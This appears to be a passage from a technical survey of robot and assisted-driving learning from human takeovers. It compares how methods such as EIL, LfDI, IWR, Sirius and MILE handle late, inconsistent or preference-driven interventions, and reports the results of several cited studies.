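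The study may exaggerate how much people care about progress. According to Teegavarapu and colleagues, participants intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making insufficient progress. If the instructions to participants used those words, the wording partly produced the result. A simulated arm that picks up objects also poses no danger, so a supervisor can wait, while someone watching a car head for a wall has to react to what it is doing now.

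### Human corrections are often poor

The same recordings raise doubts about the explicit signal. In these tasks the robot gets a reward only for reaching the goal, so an action's value indicates roughly how many steps remain after it. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the steps remaining after a person's action by those remaining after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations. In 83.0% of the takeover segments, people made slower progress than an expert would have, and in 30.1% they moved the robot further from the goal.

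Even so, the human's corrective action was better than the robot's action in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant. But EIL's constraint for corrective pairs is much stronger, because it requires the human action to score better than every alternative.

Some of the apparent clumsiness may come from how it was measured. If the reference policy has learned to grasp an object from the right, a person who approaches from the left can look inefficient even if both ways work. Teegavarapu and colleagues think such differences in strategy explain why people's corrections diverged from what the robot eventually learned. The learned value function may also be less accurate for actions that the reference policy rarely takes. And a steering wheel is more familiar than a SpaceMouse, so drivers' corrections may well be better.

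### A model of when people take over

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding about progress into a simulated supervisor. The probability that it intervenes at step t is

α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

Here δ is the progress below which the robot counts as stalled, and α and β come from the rates at which people intervened. Teegavarapu and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 32 and values of δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept one setting for all participants and tasks. They then tested the model on human data that they had held back:

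| Basis for predicting an intervention | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of real interventions the model predicted. The progress model does best on both, but more than four out of five of its predictions are false alarms. Stalled progress evidently makes an intervention more likely but doesn't determine when it happens.

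A simulated supervisor can still be useful if it leads a builder to the right learning method. To test this, Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the six methods from their trial with four human supervisors by final success rate, then did the same with simulated supervisors. The progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly, with a rank correlation of 1.0. Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But two of the six were versions of the team's own method, and two others, RLIF and HIL, failed to learn, so the order within those pairs is weak evidence about the rest.

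The choice of simulated supervisor changed the ranking. For instance, a supervisor that reacted to the value of the current action favoured HG-DAgger. EIL wasn't among the six methods, but its own tests used a similar simulated supervisor, although that one looked ahead by scoring 15-step plans. Still, anyone comparing EIL with HG-DAgger in simulation should also try a supervisor that responds to stalled progress.

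### Takeovers out of taste

The participants in that study were trying to help a robot finish a task, but drivers who use an assistance system on their way to work have other motives. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked Porsche employees to commute for a week with a system that controls the car's speed but not its steering. It follows speed limits, slows down for bends and keeps its distance from the car in front. After each intervention, the drivers recorded a voice memo explaining why.

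Schwager (2026), in *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, gives a fuller analysis of the same drives. The final data cover 17 drivers, 4,334 kilometres and 3,347 interventions. If each driver counts equally, the reasons were as follows:

| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.4% | Taking a roundabout faster |
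| Situation the system can't handle | 27.5% | Braking for a red light |
| Wrong sensor or map data | 12.7% | An undetected car ahead |
| Other | 6.5% | Pressing a pedal by accident |

These figures include 909 changes to the set speed, which are not takeovers in EIL's sense. Schwager's breakdown by control implies that preference still accounts for about 45% of the 2,438 remaining interventions, nearly all of which used the pedals. In the preference cases, the system was working as designed and the driver wanted something else.

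Preferences differed between drivers: Schwager and colleagues found that six drivers made over 80% of the interventions to brake later for a lower speed limit. Preferences also depended on the place. The study looked at 1,185 combinations of a driver and a location that the driver had passed at least three times with a chance to intervene. Drivers intervened on at least two-thirds of their passes in 29% of these combinations and on at most a quarter in 59%. They were inconsistent in the other 12%. These cut-offs are lenient, but the consistency still looks real, because a driver who decided by tossing a coin would have counted as inconsistent in 37.5% of locations with three or four passes.

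This consistency largely disappeared when Schwager looked at types of places instead of individual ones. Four of the 17 drivers intervened in the same direction on at least 90% of their passes through roundabouts, but no driver was that consistent for bends, turns, straight roads or changes of speed limit. A driver might speed up in one bend on every commute and not intervene in another that looks similar on a map.

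In EIL, two similar bends with opposite labels contradict each other unless the features include whatever makes the driver treat them differently. Adding location as a feature would resolve the contradiction, but the learner could not then apply what it learned to a new road. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) doubt that ordinary drivers are consistent enough for methods such as EIL, and their method instead adjusts the car's speed at particular places.

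People also take over before anything has gone wrong. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), which draws on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance systems, lists anticipation among the reasons. A driver who sees roadworks ahead may switch the system off while it is still driving well.

### When doing nothing is not approval

The commuters' answers give some support to EIL's interpretation of inaction. Thirteen of the 17 agreed that they were satisfied with the system outside the situations where they had intervened, three were neutral and one disagreed. Most also said they generally corrected behaviour they disliked.

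But some drivers let small or brief deviations pass. One with a long commute grew tired of intervening and eventually put up with the system's behaviour. Another felt that correcting it was futile because it would drive the same way next time. Supervisors should be less likely to give up like this if the learner visibly improves, but they may well become discouraged if several rounds of training bring no change.

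Drivers also made fewer preference interventions on their first commute than on later ones. This evidence is tentative, because Schwager tested each of eight drives separately and found a significant difference only for the first (p = 0.02). In pilot tests, too, people who were new to the system used it more cautiously and corrected it only once they knew it. Early in a project, a supervisor who doesn't intervene may therefore still be learning what the robot normally does.

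People may stop watching as they gain experience. *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025) followed 14 drivers who were new to partial automation during a month with Tesla's Autopilot. They learned how the system's attention reminders worked and found periods when they could do other things. A log of those periods would show no takeovers, so EIL would count every step as acceptable.

### What each departure does to the labels

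EIL labels a failure acceptable when nobody notices it. If a car scrapes along a wall for six steps of a 70-step run while the supervisor is looking elsewhere, EIL labels all 70 pairs acceptable, including the six from the scrape.

How much harm this does depends on how often it happens. Suppose one kind of swerve always has the same features and gets the score q. If n_u of the recorded steps carry the unacceptable label and n_a the acceptable one, then with B = 0 and a margin of 1 they cost

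n_u · max(0, 1 − q) + n_a · max(0, 1 + q)

The loss is lowest at q = 1 if most of the labels are "unacceptable" and at q = −1 if most are "acceptable". A few missed swerves therefore don't move the minimum, as long as other data don't affect the same weights.

Because the vote counts steps, however, missed failures get extra weight. A swerve that the supervisor catches adds at most the window's 15 unacceptable steps, while a missed swerve that lasts 30 steps adds 30 acceptable ones. One missed swerve then cancels out two caught ones. If the supervisor misses more than a third of the swerves, the threshold terms train the learner to treat swerving as acceptable.

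A takeover out of preference has the opposite effect, since EIL labels competent driving as unacceptable. The label is correct by EIL's definition, because the good-enough region contains whatever this particular supervisor tolerates, and that excludes slow roundabouts for a driver who dislikes them. It is also the right label if the aim is a car whose owner doesn't need to take over.

It becomes a problem when a builder treats the labels as a record of safety, or pools several people's data. In Schwager and colleagues' study, the six drivers who wanted to brake later were in the minority. If the data were pooled, the majority's labels would probably outweigh theirs, and the resulting policy would keep braking too early for them. Spencer and colleagues note that using several supervisors requires more care and leave the problem to future work.

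Takeovers at red lights and before roadworks mislead the learner more, because their cause may be missing from the features. The window then covers 15 steps of ordinary driving, and the learner can only treat something about ordinary driving as a mistake. Accidental takeovers have the same effect on a smaller scale. They made up 2.4% of the commuters' interventions, but in the driving simulator used by Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, the system learned from them too, and drivers found the results irritating and hard to undo.

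Failures that the expert misses are usually more dangerous than takeovers made out of taste or anticipation, because they teach the learner to tolerate bad driving. Those takeovers tend to worsen the learner's performance by steering it away from behaviour that was fine.

### Checks on a builder's own logs

The most urgent check is for failures that nobody noticed. A builder can search the log for collisions, boundary crossings and other events that sensors detect reliably, and count how many led to a takeover. If a run contains a collision but no takeover, the steps before the collision should get the unacceptable label anyway. For subtler faults, a second person can review a random sample of the stretches without a takeover. If the reviewer finds no faults in 100 stretches, the true rate of faulty stretches could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

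It also helps to ask supervisors why they took over. A voice memo takes seconds, and the reason can be hard to recover later. Schwager trained a classifier to infer the reason from the car's own signals. It recognised at least 90% of the cases of every type when drivers used the accelerator out of preference, but only 50% to 75%, depending on the type, when they used the brake out of preference. It often failed to distinguish drivers who wanted to take a turn more slowly from those who were giving way, because the recorded signals contained almost nothing about surrounding traffic. If the reasons are recorded, a builder can remove accidental takeovers and those caused by things the robot can't sense, and decide separately what to do about those made out of preference.

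To find out whether stalled progress matters, the builder can fit two simple models that predict takeovers, one from the current features alone and one that also uses changes over the last few seconds. The builder should test both on whole runs left out of training, because neighbouring steps in a run are nearly identical. If the model with history predicts clearly better, the score function probably needs history too.

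A supervisor's consistency is easy to test by having them watch the same 20 or 30 recorded clips on two days and press a button whenever a takeover seems necessary. Watching a clip is less tense than supervising a moving robot, so the timing may differ from real use, but large disagreements between the two days suggest that the supervisor's takeovers are inconsistent. If several people supervise, they should all watch the same clips. The builder should also plot the takeover rate against time within each session and across sessions. A falling rate suggests improvement only if the reviewed sample also shows that faults are becoming rarer.

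The builder also needs to check the corrections separately, for example by comparing the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle or to the goal at the start and end of each takeover. If many takeovers leave the robot no better off, λ = 1 may give the imitation term too much weight.

EIL doesn't need a label for every step, so a builder can leave out doubtful ones, such as steps from the first session, the end of a long shift or a takeover nobody can explain. To check whether these steps hurt training, the builder can train once with them and once without them, then compare takeover and collision rates on new runs.

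## Allowing for late takeovers

A supervisor can judge a robot's behaviour correctly and still take over late. People look away, wait to see whether the robot will recover, or notice a slow drift only once it is large. *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) shows seven snapshots from a driving simulator. The car is already out of its lane in the first, but the expert doesn't act until the fourth.

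### How lateness damages both signals

In the cornering run, the car started to swerve at step 26 and the person took over at step 41, so EIL's 15-step window covered exactly the swerve. If the person had taken over ten steps later, the window would have covered steps 36 to 50, and EIL would have labelled the first ten steps of the swerve acceptable, when a slight turn of the wheel would still have been enough to correct it. With a delay of 15 steps, EIL would have labelled all of steps 26 to 40 acceptable.

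Late takeovers also make the expert's corrections less useful for learning. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path until the expert grabs the controls just before it hits a tree. The robot learns how to avoid the tree, but it may not learn how to stay on the path. If it doesn't, it will keep veering off and the expert will have to keep rescuing it, until an earlier takeover shows it how to correct the drift while it is small.

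They measured this on Humanoid, a simulated human-like body that has to walk. People can't control it, so a trained policy played the expert and took over when the learner's errors had added up to a set amount. HG-DAgger trained on three datasets with equal numbers of expert actions:

| Delay of the takeovers | Reward | Early terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
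| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

High delay cut HG-DAgger's reward by a fifth and tripled its terminations. HG-DAgger ignores the implicit signal, so the whole drop in performance comes from worse corrections.

Pronovost and colleagues tested the implicit signal alone in a moon-landing simulation where the supervisor only stops the lander. They delayed each stop by a fixed number of steps. RLIF, which learns only from the stops, landed successfully in 62% of runs without a delay and in 1% with a delay of 32 steps. At delays in between, its success rate varied from 27% to 46%, with wide margins of error. Pronovost and colleagues attribute the drop to credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused the stop. RIFT, which also stays close to a prior policy, succeeded in at least 99% of runs at every delay up to 64 steps. A learner that starts with a rough policy for the task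 depends much less on the timing of the stops.

However, a later takeover can be more useful. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had an expert take over a simulated drawer-opening task at one of six fixed steps and finish it. They then trained a separate policy for each takeover step, using the same number of expert actions each time. The policy succeeded in 42% of trials when the expert had taken over immediately, and in 78% when the expert had waited until step 80. With early takeovers, many of the expert actions were movements that the robot could already do.

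However, in 12 of 15 combinations of task and robot model, the policy learned less from takeovers triggered by visible failure than from complete demonstrations with the same number of expert actions. The takeovers followed programmed rules, so these experiments show how timing affects the data but not how people time their takeovers.

### A takeover as accumulated error

Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), which Zhu and colleagues published in October 2026, builds delay into the model of the supervisor. EIL's simulated supervisor takes over when a single action scores too badly. In LfDI, the supervisor has a private cost c\*(s, a) for each step and takes over at step t when the recent costs add up to more than a tolerance α:

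c\*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c\*(s_t, a_t) > α

The window w is 30 steps in the paper's example. If the car drifts at a cost of 0.2 per step, a supervisor with a tolerance of 1 takes over at the sixth step, and one with a tolerance of 3 takes over at the sixteenth. A single action with a very high cost can still trigger a takeover at once. Steps under the supervisor's control count as having zero cost.

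The learner can't observe α, so LfDI asks the supervisor to grade each takeover in hindsight:

1. The robot had made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown or a small deviation.
2. It had made a significant mistake that would have led to a crash within ten steps, had slowed down a lot, or had missed a clear chance to finish the task.
3. It was in a critical state, and the run would have ended without immediate action.
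4. It had already crashed, or the supervisor took over too late to save the run.

Zhu and colleagues kept the scale coarse because people are poor at giving exact numbers. The supervisor can grade each takeover right after it happens or wait until all the driving is done. The grades describe how bad the situation had become and don't directly measure how long the supervisor waited, so a sudden, severe mistake that the supervisor catches at once would also get a 3. This suits the model, which treats tolerance as an amount of accumulated error.

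In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor started with a low target for α and raised it as the policy improved, to imitate a person who comes to trust the robot. Human supervisors treated the target as guidance and reported the grade that actually applied. The team also let the policy drive unsupervised for some runs and gave every crash a grade of 4.

### Comparing one stretch of driving with another

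EIL has to decide whether each step before a takeover was acceptable. LfDI compares the total costs of two recorded segments of length w instead. One segment ends in a takeover and has the grade α_i. The other contains no takeover and carries the tolerance α_j that applied during its run. If α_i is at least as high as α_j, the segment that ends in a takeover must have cost more:

cost of takeover segment > α_i ≥ α_j ≥ cost of untouched segment

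Suppose segment A ends with the car about to hit a barrier, which the supervisor grades 3. Segment B comes from another run with no takeover, and its supervisor had a tolerance of 2. A's cost must be above 3 and B's at most 2, so A is worse. Segment C also has no takeover, but its supervisor had a tolerance of 4. C's cost could be 3.8 while A's is only 3.1, or C's could be zero. A and C therefore can't be ranked, and the pair adds nothing to the loss.

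LfDI trains a neural network c(s, a) to reproduce these comparisons. If C_A and C_B are the network's total costs for the two segments, the probability it assigns to A being worse is

P = e^{C_A} / (e^{C_A} + e^{C_B})

and the loss for the pair is −ln P. Suppose the network starts with totals of 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B. Then P is 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. If training moves the totals to 2.5 and 0.5, P rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

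Within A, this loss raises the cost of every step equally, including any steps of good driving. The network can still learn to distinguish good driving from swerves because it trains on many pairs. Good driving also occurs in untouched segments, where the loss lowers its cost again, whereas swerves occur mostly before takeovers.

The grades matter most for the steps that EIL mislabels. In the delayed cornering run, where the takeover comes at step 51, a segment that ends at step 35 contains the start of the swerve but no takeover, so EIL labels every step in it acceptable. If the tolerance was 3, LfDI assumes only that the segment's cost was at most 3. It therefore ranks the segment's cost below that of takeovers graded 3 or 4, but does not rank it against driving that prompted a grade 1 takeover.

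### Anchoring the cost

A constant cost brings EIL's printed loss to zero, but here it gives P = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 for every pair. However, the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the costs. Both segments have the same length, so adding 5 to the cost of every step, or subtracting 5, changes no comparison.

LfDI fixes the zero point with a second loss, using states in which the supervisor's action a\* is known. It adds random noise ε to that action and trains the network to predict the size of the noise:

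(c(s, a\* + ε) − ‖ε‖)²

The supervisor's own action should therefore have a cost of 0, and steering that differs from it by 0.3 should have a cost of 0.3. This is crude, because it penalizes a deviation towards the wall as much as an equal one away from it, but the comparisons between segments can supply some of the missing detail.

The full loss for the cost network is β times the comparison loss, plus the noisy-expert loss, plus a penalty on large weights. Once the cost network is trained, LfDI trains a new policy π from scratch to minimise

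c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a\*‖² + λ_π‖θ_π‖²

The first term applies in every recorded state, the second only where the supervisor acted, and the third penalises large policy weights θ_π. The policy therefore learns to copy the corrections and, elsewhere, to choose actions whose predicted cost is close to zero.

The anchor is essential because the first term squares the cost. Suppose a good action should have a cost of 0 and a bad one a cost of 5, but the network's costs are all 5 too low. Every comparison between actions is still correct, but the good action's cost is now −5, which squares to 25, while the bad action's is 0, so the policy will favor the bad action.

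### Results on four simulated tasks

Three of the tasks are traffic simulations with human supervisors. On Highway, the car has to get as far as possible in 500 steps on a busy four-lane road. On Roundabout, it has to enter and leave at the right exit, and on Intersection, it has to turn left across traffic. A run ends early if the car collides, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side. The fourth task is Humanoid, with long delays before takeovers.

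| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: ended early | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: ended early | Intersection: completed | Intersection: ended early | Humanoid: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% | 3,344 |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% | 2,433 |
| Noisy-expert loss only | 381 | 84% | 56% | 40% | 50% | 45% | 3,587 |
| Human comparisons of segments | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% | 3,739 |
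| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% | 3,863 |

The human comparisons are an alternative to LfDI's automatic ones, but they take more work. A person (or, for Humanoid, a program) judged which of two segments was worse, at least as many times as there were takeovers. The cost network also trained on the noisy-expert loss.

LfDI has the lowest rate of early endings on all three traffic tasks, but the gain is large only on Highway. Zhu and colleagues collected over 2,200 takeovers on Highway because the initial policy was so poor, compared with about 800 on Roundabout and 1,000 on Intersection. More takeovers should help LfDI, since it learns from them. On Intersection, other cars sometimes crash and block the road, which limits how often any method can finish. On Humanoid, LfDI's lead over human comparisons is well within one standard deviation.

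EIL's results were mixed. On Highway it got a quarter as far as HG-DAgger, and every run ended early. It also did worst on Humanoid. But on Roundabout fewer runs ended early than with HG-DAgger, and it completed as many, although the difference in early endings is only about one standard deviation.

On Highway, EIL fell far below HG-DAgger, which contradicts the claim by Spencer and colleagues that a badly chosen window makes EIL degrade smoothly towards HG-DAgger. However, a rival team built this version of EIL, using neural networks and continuous actions in place of a linear score and 64 manoeuvres. Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Labelling everything outside the window acceptable worked poorly, as did labelling all 30 steps unacceptable. They settled on labelling steps acceptable only if they came more than 30 steps before a takeover, which apparently left the last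 five steps labelled unacceptable and the 25 before them unlabelled.

Zhu and colleagues attribute EIL's failure to late takeovers, which led it to classify already dangerous driving as acceptable. That is plausible, but their ablations suggest another cause.

### What happens when parts of LfDI are missing

The ablations, all on Highway, remove or change one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Distance | Ended early | Speed |
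|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 2.23 |
| Target tolerances instead of the supervisor's grades | 706 | 58% | 2.20 |
| No unsupervised runs | 833 | 50% | 2.29 |
| No noisy-expert loss | 381 | 99% | 3.01 |
| Several cost networks combined | 970 | 28% | 2.22 |

Without the noisy-expert loss, LfDI did worse than HG-DAgger, even though this version combined several cost networks, which otherwise helped. It drove faster than any other method and almost always crashed. EIL behaved the same way, with a speed of 2.77 and every run ending early, in a crash or otherwise. The description of the EIL version doesn't mention such a loss either, so the lack of one may explain much of EIL's poor performance. Adding the noisy-expert loss to EIL, or running EIL on Highway with prompt takeovers, could separate the effect of the missing loss from that of late takeovers. Zhu and colleagues report neither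 test.

The supervisor's grades improve performance. When the program used the target tolerance instead, the car covered 222 fewer units of distance. It still went much farther than with HG-DAgger, so even rough information about lateness helps. The version without unsupervised runs is a fairer comparison, because HG-DAgger does not learn from driving without an expert. That version covered 833 units, still over 60% more than HG-DAgger.

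### Moving the correction back in time

Another approach is to pretend that the person acted sooner. Bi and colleagues do this with a method they call backtracking. It keeps the last M steps before a takeover but replaces the robot's actions in them with values between its action M steps earlier and the person's first correction. If the robot was steering at 0 four steps before the takeover and the person steers at 0.8, straight-line interpolation gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for the steps between. EIL would mark these steps as bad, whereas backtracking gives the learner better actions for them. The method assumes that the robot was still behaving well M steps before the takeover.

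Schwager and colleagues apply a similar idea in their 2026 simulator study of a system that controls a car's speed. The system follows a speed profile, which gives a target speed for every point on the route. After each drive, it turns the driver's use of the pedals into a new profile:

1. It stretches each takeover backwards along the road by half its length, leaving the end in place. A press of the accelerator from 100 m to 140 m becomes one from 80 m to 140 m. The start moves back by at most the distance covered in three seconds, and by less near sharp bends.
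2. It shifts the speeds at the start of the stretched takeover to match the car's speed there, and fades this shift out towards the end, so that the profile doesn't jump.
3. It averages the result with the original profile and smooths it. If the system wanted 70 km/h and the driver 80, the new target is 75.

In symbols, a point at distance d_i in a takeover that ends at d_n moves to

d_i′ = d_i − 0.5 · (d_n − d_i)

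The stretching compensates for late reactions and the averaging for exaggerated ones. The next drive starts from the new profile. If the driver pushes the speed up to 80 again, the target becomes 77.5, so a consistent driver can bring the target close to their preferred speed in a few drives.

Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove a 4.5 km rural route in a moving simulator. Each first used the ordinary system and then the adaptive one, with two drives per system in which they could intervene and a final one in which they could not. The results were as follows:

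| Measure | Ordinary system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with any intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

Forty of the 43 drivers rated the adaptive system's speed profile higher. Six still preferred the ordinary system overall, and several drivers said they had marked the adaptive one down because it didn't explain why it was driving above or below the displayed speed.

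The figure for pedals is the best guide to the effect on takeovers, because much of the drop in the combined rate comes from the adaptive system keeping drivers' changes to the set speed. It copies these changes directly, without stretching or averaging, and the study then counts only new ones. Practice on the route may also have contributed, since every driver used the adaptive system second. No version of the system left out the stretching, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from allowing for late reactions.

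### Helping the supervisor act sooner

Some lateness is avoidable if the supervisor can see what the robot is about to do. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave the supervisor of a real robot arm a headset that draws the next 1.5 seconds of planned movement in the workspace. They collected five runs with corrections in the ordinary way and five with the preview, then trained policies on each set. One method cloned the person's actions, as HG-DAgger does. The other, PHIL, also used the robot's rejected plans, and learned to prefer what the person did to what the robot had planned from the same position. Success rates over 25 trials, in per cent, were as follows:

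| Training method and data | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, ordinary takeovers | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 |
| Cloning, takeovers with preview | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 |
| Cloning, a mixture of both | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 |
| PHIL, ordinary takeovers | 48 | 36 | 24 | 16 |
| PHIL, takeovers with preview | 56 | 68 | 52 | 40 |
| PHIL, a mixture of both | 16 | 20 | 0 | 12 |

Cloning didn't consistently improve with earlier takeovers, and it did best on a mixture of early and late ones. A robot trained only on early corrections may not learn how to recover once something has gone wrong. The preview improved PHIL's results on all four tasks, but mixing early and late takeovers made them far worse, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. Policies trained on the earlier takeovers also made about a tenth as many recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong.

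EIL's model car would be well suited to showing the supervisor a preview, because each of its actions is already a 15-step path that a screen could display. The supervisor would then react to the plan instead of its result, so the builder would have to choose the pre-takeover window again.

### What the remedies cost

LfDI requires more work from the supervisor. At five seconds per grade, grading the 2,200 takeovers on Highway would take about three hours, on top of the driving. LfDI also needs a second network, and its best results used unsupervised runs that ended in crashes, which do no damage in a simulator but could wreck a real robot. However, it can handle delays that vary from one takeover to the next, and its cost function can apply what it learns to new places.

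Stretching takes no extra human time and very little computing. But it uses one rule for all delays, and the factor of 0.5 came from inspecting earlier recordings. The rule also ties the size of the shift to the length of the takeover, although a distracted driver may react very late and then correct the problem quickly. Stretching suits a car that repeats the same route and changes only its speed, because a speed that is right at one point is usually reasonable 20 metres earlier. Shifting steering is riskier, because the hard turn that saves a car beside a wall could cause a crash if made a second sooner. A builder would therefore need to blend the actions, as Bi and colleagues do, and check the result in simulation.

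A builder may be able to get rough grades from the log itself. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the robot decides when to ask for help, and it asks sooner in future if the expert's first movement undid what the robot had just been doing. A builder could look for the same reversals in recordings of human takeovers and ask the supervisor to grade only the unclear cases. The builder could also use the grades to set the length of EIL's window for each takeover, short for grade 1 and longer for grade 3. That would be much simpler than LfDI, but it is untested, and it would still label every step in the longer window as bad.

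## Choosing between constraints and other uses of the same data

EIL turns the steps around a takeover into limits on a score. Other methods turn the same recordings into examples to copy, a probability to fit, target values, preferences or rewards. The methods differ mainly in how they use uninterrupted steps, which steps they attribute a takeover to, and what they assume about the supervisor. EIL sets an upper limit on the score of uninterrupted steps, attributes a takeover to a fixed window of steps before it, and assumes that the supervisor reacts promptly and consistently.

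### Copying the robot's own steps

Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) trains the policy to imitate both the person and the robot. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues developed it in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) for robot arm tasks with bottlenecks, such as pushing a pod into a coffee machine, where only a narrow range of movements succeeds. People tend to take over when the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck and let go once it is through, so IWR gives their corrections extra weight. It also trains on the robot's own actions for stability, because a policy trained only on corrections can change a lot from one round to the next and start failing in new places. Imitating its old actions keeps the policy close to its previous behaviour, so it still reaches the states that the corrections cover.

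Each training batch contains equal numbers of human and robot steps, and the loss is

‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

where I marks a step under human control and R one of the robot's own. In the cornering run, with 12 human steps and 40 robot steps, each human step therefore weighs 3.3 times as much as a robot step. The three training rounds described earlier contain 24 human steps and 130 robot steps, which raises the ratio to 5.4. Corrections thus gain weight as they become rarer, whereas in EIL's summed loss the acceptable pairs gain influence.

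Mandlekar and colleagues also ran the comparison on shared recordings that is missing for EIL. One operator supervised a threading task and three supervised coffee making, each starting with 30 demonstrations and then doing three rounds of takeovers. Both methods then trained on both sets of recordings, with these success rates in per cent:

| Training method | Threading, HG-DAgger's recordings | Threading, IWR's recordings | Coffee, HG-DAgger's recordings | Coffee, IWR's recordings |
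|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 81.3 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| IWR | 87.3 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 87.5 |

The figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so they are all somewhat inflated. But IWR leads by 6 to 16 points on identical data, and that lead depends on the equal sampling. When each method collected its own threading data, copying the robot's steps without equal sampling gave 74.7%, no better than HG-DAgger.

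In Li and colleagues' tests, described earlier, IWR did worse than learning from corrections alone. One likely reason is that the robot's uninterrupted steps were worse than in Mandlekar and colleagues' tests. Mandlekar and colleagues' operators watched throughout and helped the robot complete the task, so most of its recorded actions came from successful runs, whereas Li and colleagues' simulated teacher let more poor arm movements pass. This can't be the whole explanation, because copying only successful runs didn't help Li and colleagues' policy either. A builder can't assume that an IWR result on one robot will carry over to another.

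Sirius refines the weighting. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, sort the recorded steps into demonstrations, corrections, ordinary robot steps and robot steps just before a takeover. The policy then maximises the average of

w(s, a) · log π(a | s)

where the weight w is high for corrections and low for the steps before a takeover. Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods, over four tasks in total. They designed the system for robots already at work, so one policy does the job while the next one trains. It can also discard most of its old data: with 15% of the full memory, it did as well as with all of it, or better.

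Sirius has a window of blame, like EIL, but uses it more weakly. Giving a step zero weight is the same as deleting it, and any positive weight still pulls the policy towards the robot's action. If the car has learned to swerve from other data, such as similar-looking steps outside the window, Sirius has no term that pushes it away from swerving. EIL does, because it raises the score of the swerve. This push helps when the labels are right but does harm when they are wrong, whereas deleting a good step by mistake loses only one example.

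### Modelling the decision to take over

In EIL's model, the supervisor takes over whenever the robot crosses a fixed border. Korkmaz and Bıyık replace the border with a probability. Their method, MILE, assumes that people decide before they can see the robot's next action, so they have to rely on what they expect it to do. They take over if their own action would be enough of an improvement to justify the effort:

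p(takeover | s, a_h) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c)

Here a_h is the action the person would take and a_r is the action the person expects the robot to take. E averages over that expectation, which Korkmaz and Bıyık call the mental model, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x, which makes this a probit model. Unlike EIL's score, Q is a value, so higher is better.

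Nobody knows the person's Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore assume that the person is a slightly noisy expert, who chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q. A difference between two values then equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, and the formula needs only the person's policy π_h:

p(takeover | s) = average over a_h of Φ(ln π_h(a_h | s) − E[ln π_h(a_r | s)] − c)

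Suppose a car near a wall can turn away or go straight, and the person would turn away with probability 0.9. Let c be 1. If the person expects the car to go straight with probability 0.8, the average of ln π_h over the expected actions is 0.2 × (−0.105) + 0.8 × (−2.303) = −1.863. Turning away then gives Φ(−0.105 + 1.863 − 1) = Φ(0.758) = 0.776, and going straight gives Φ(−1.439) = 0.075. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, these sum to a takeover probability of 71%. If the person expects the car to behave as they would, the probability is 20%.

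MILE therefore treats a step without a takeover as evidence instead of a label. In the example, such a step has a probability of 80% when the person expects good driving and 29% when they expect bad driving, a ratio of 2.7. If taking over requires more effort, so that c is 2, the ratio drops to 1.5. So MILE can give less weight to inaction when the supervisor has an awkward controller, which EIL cannot do.

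Two networks learn together. One is the learner's policy, which stands in for π_h in the formula, and the other is the mental model. For continuous actions, the loss is

0.5 · (error in predicting takeovers) + 0.5 · (error in predicting the person's corrections)

The loss for predicting takeovers covers every recorded step and is −ln p if the person took over and −ln(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted probability of a takeover. A step without a takeover can be ambiguous. If the person did nothing while the car went straight on, either going straight on was fine or the person expected the car to turn. The program can lower the loss by changing the policy or the mental model, but only changing the policy affects the driving. In the real-robot work, Korkmaz and Bıyık limit the problem by showing people three runs in advance and training the initial mental model on those runs.

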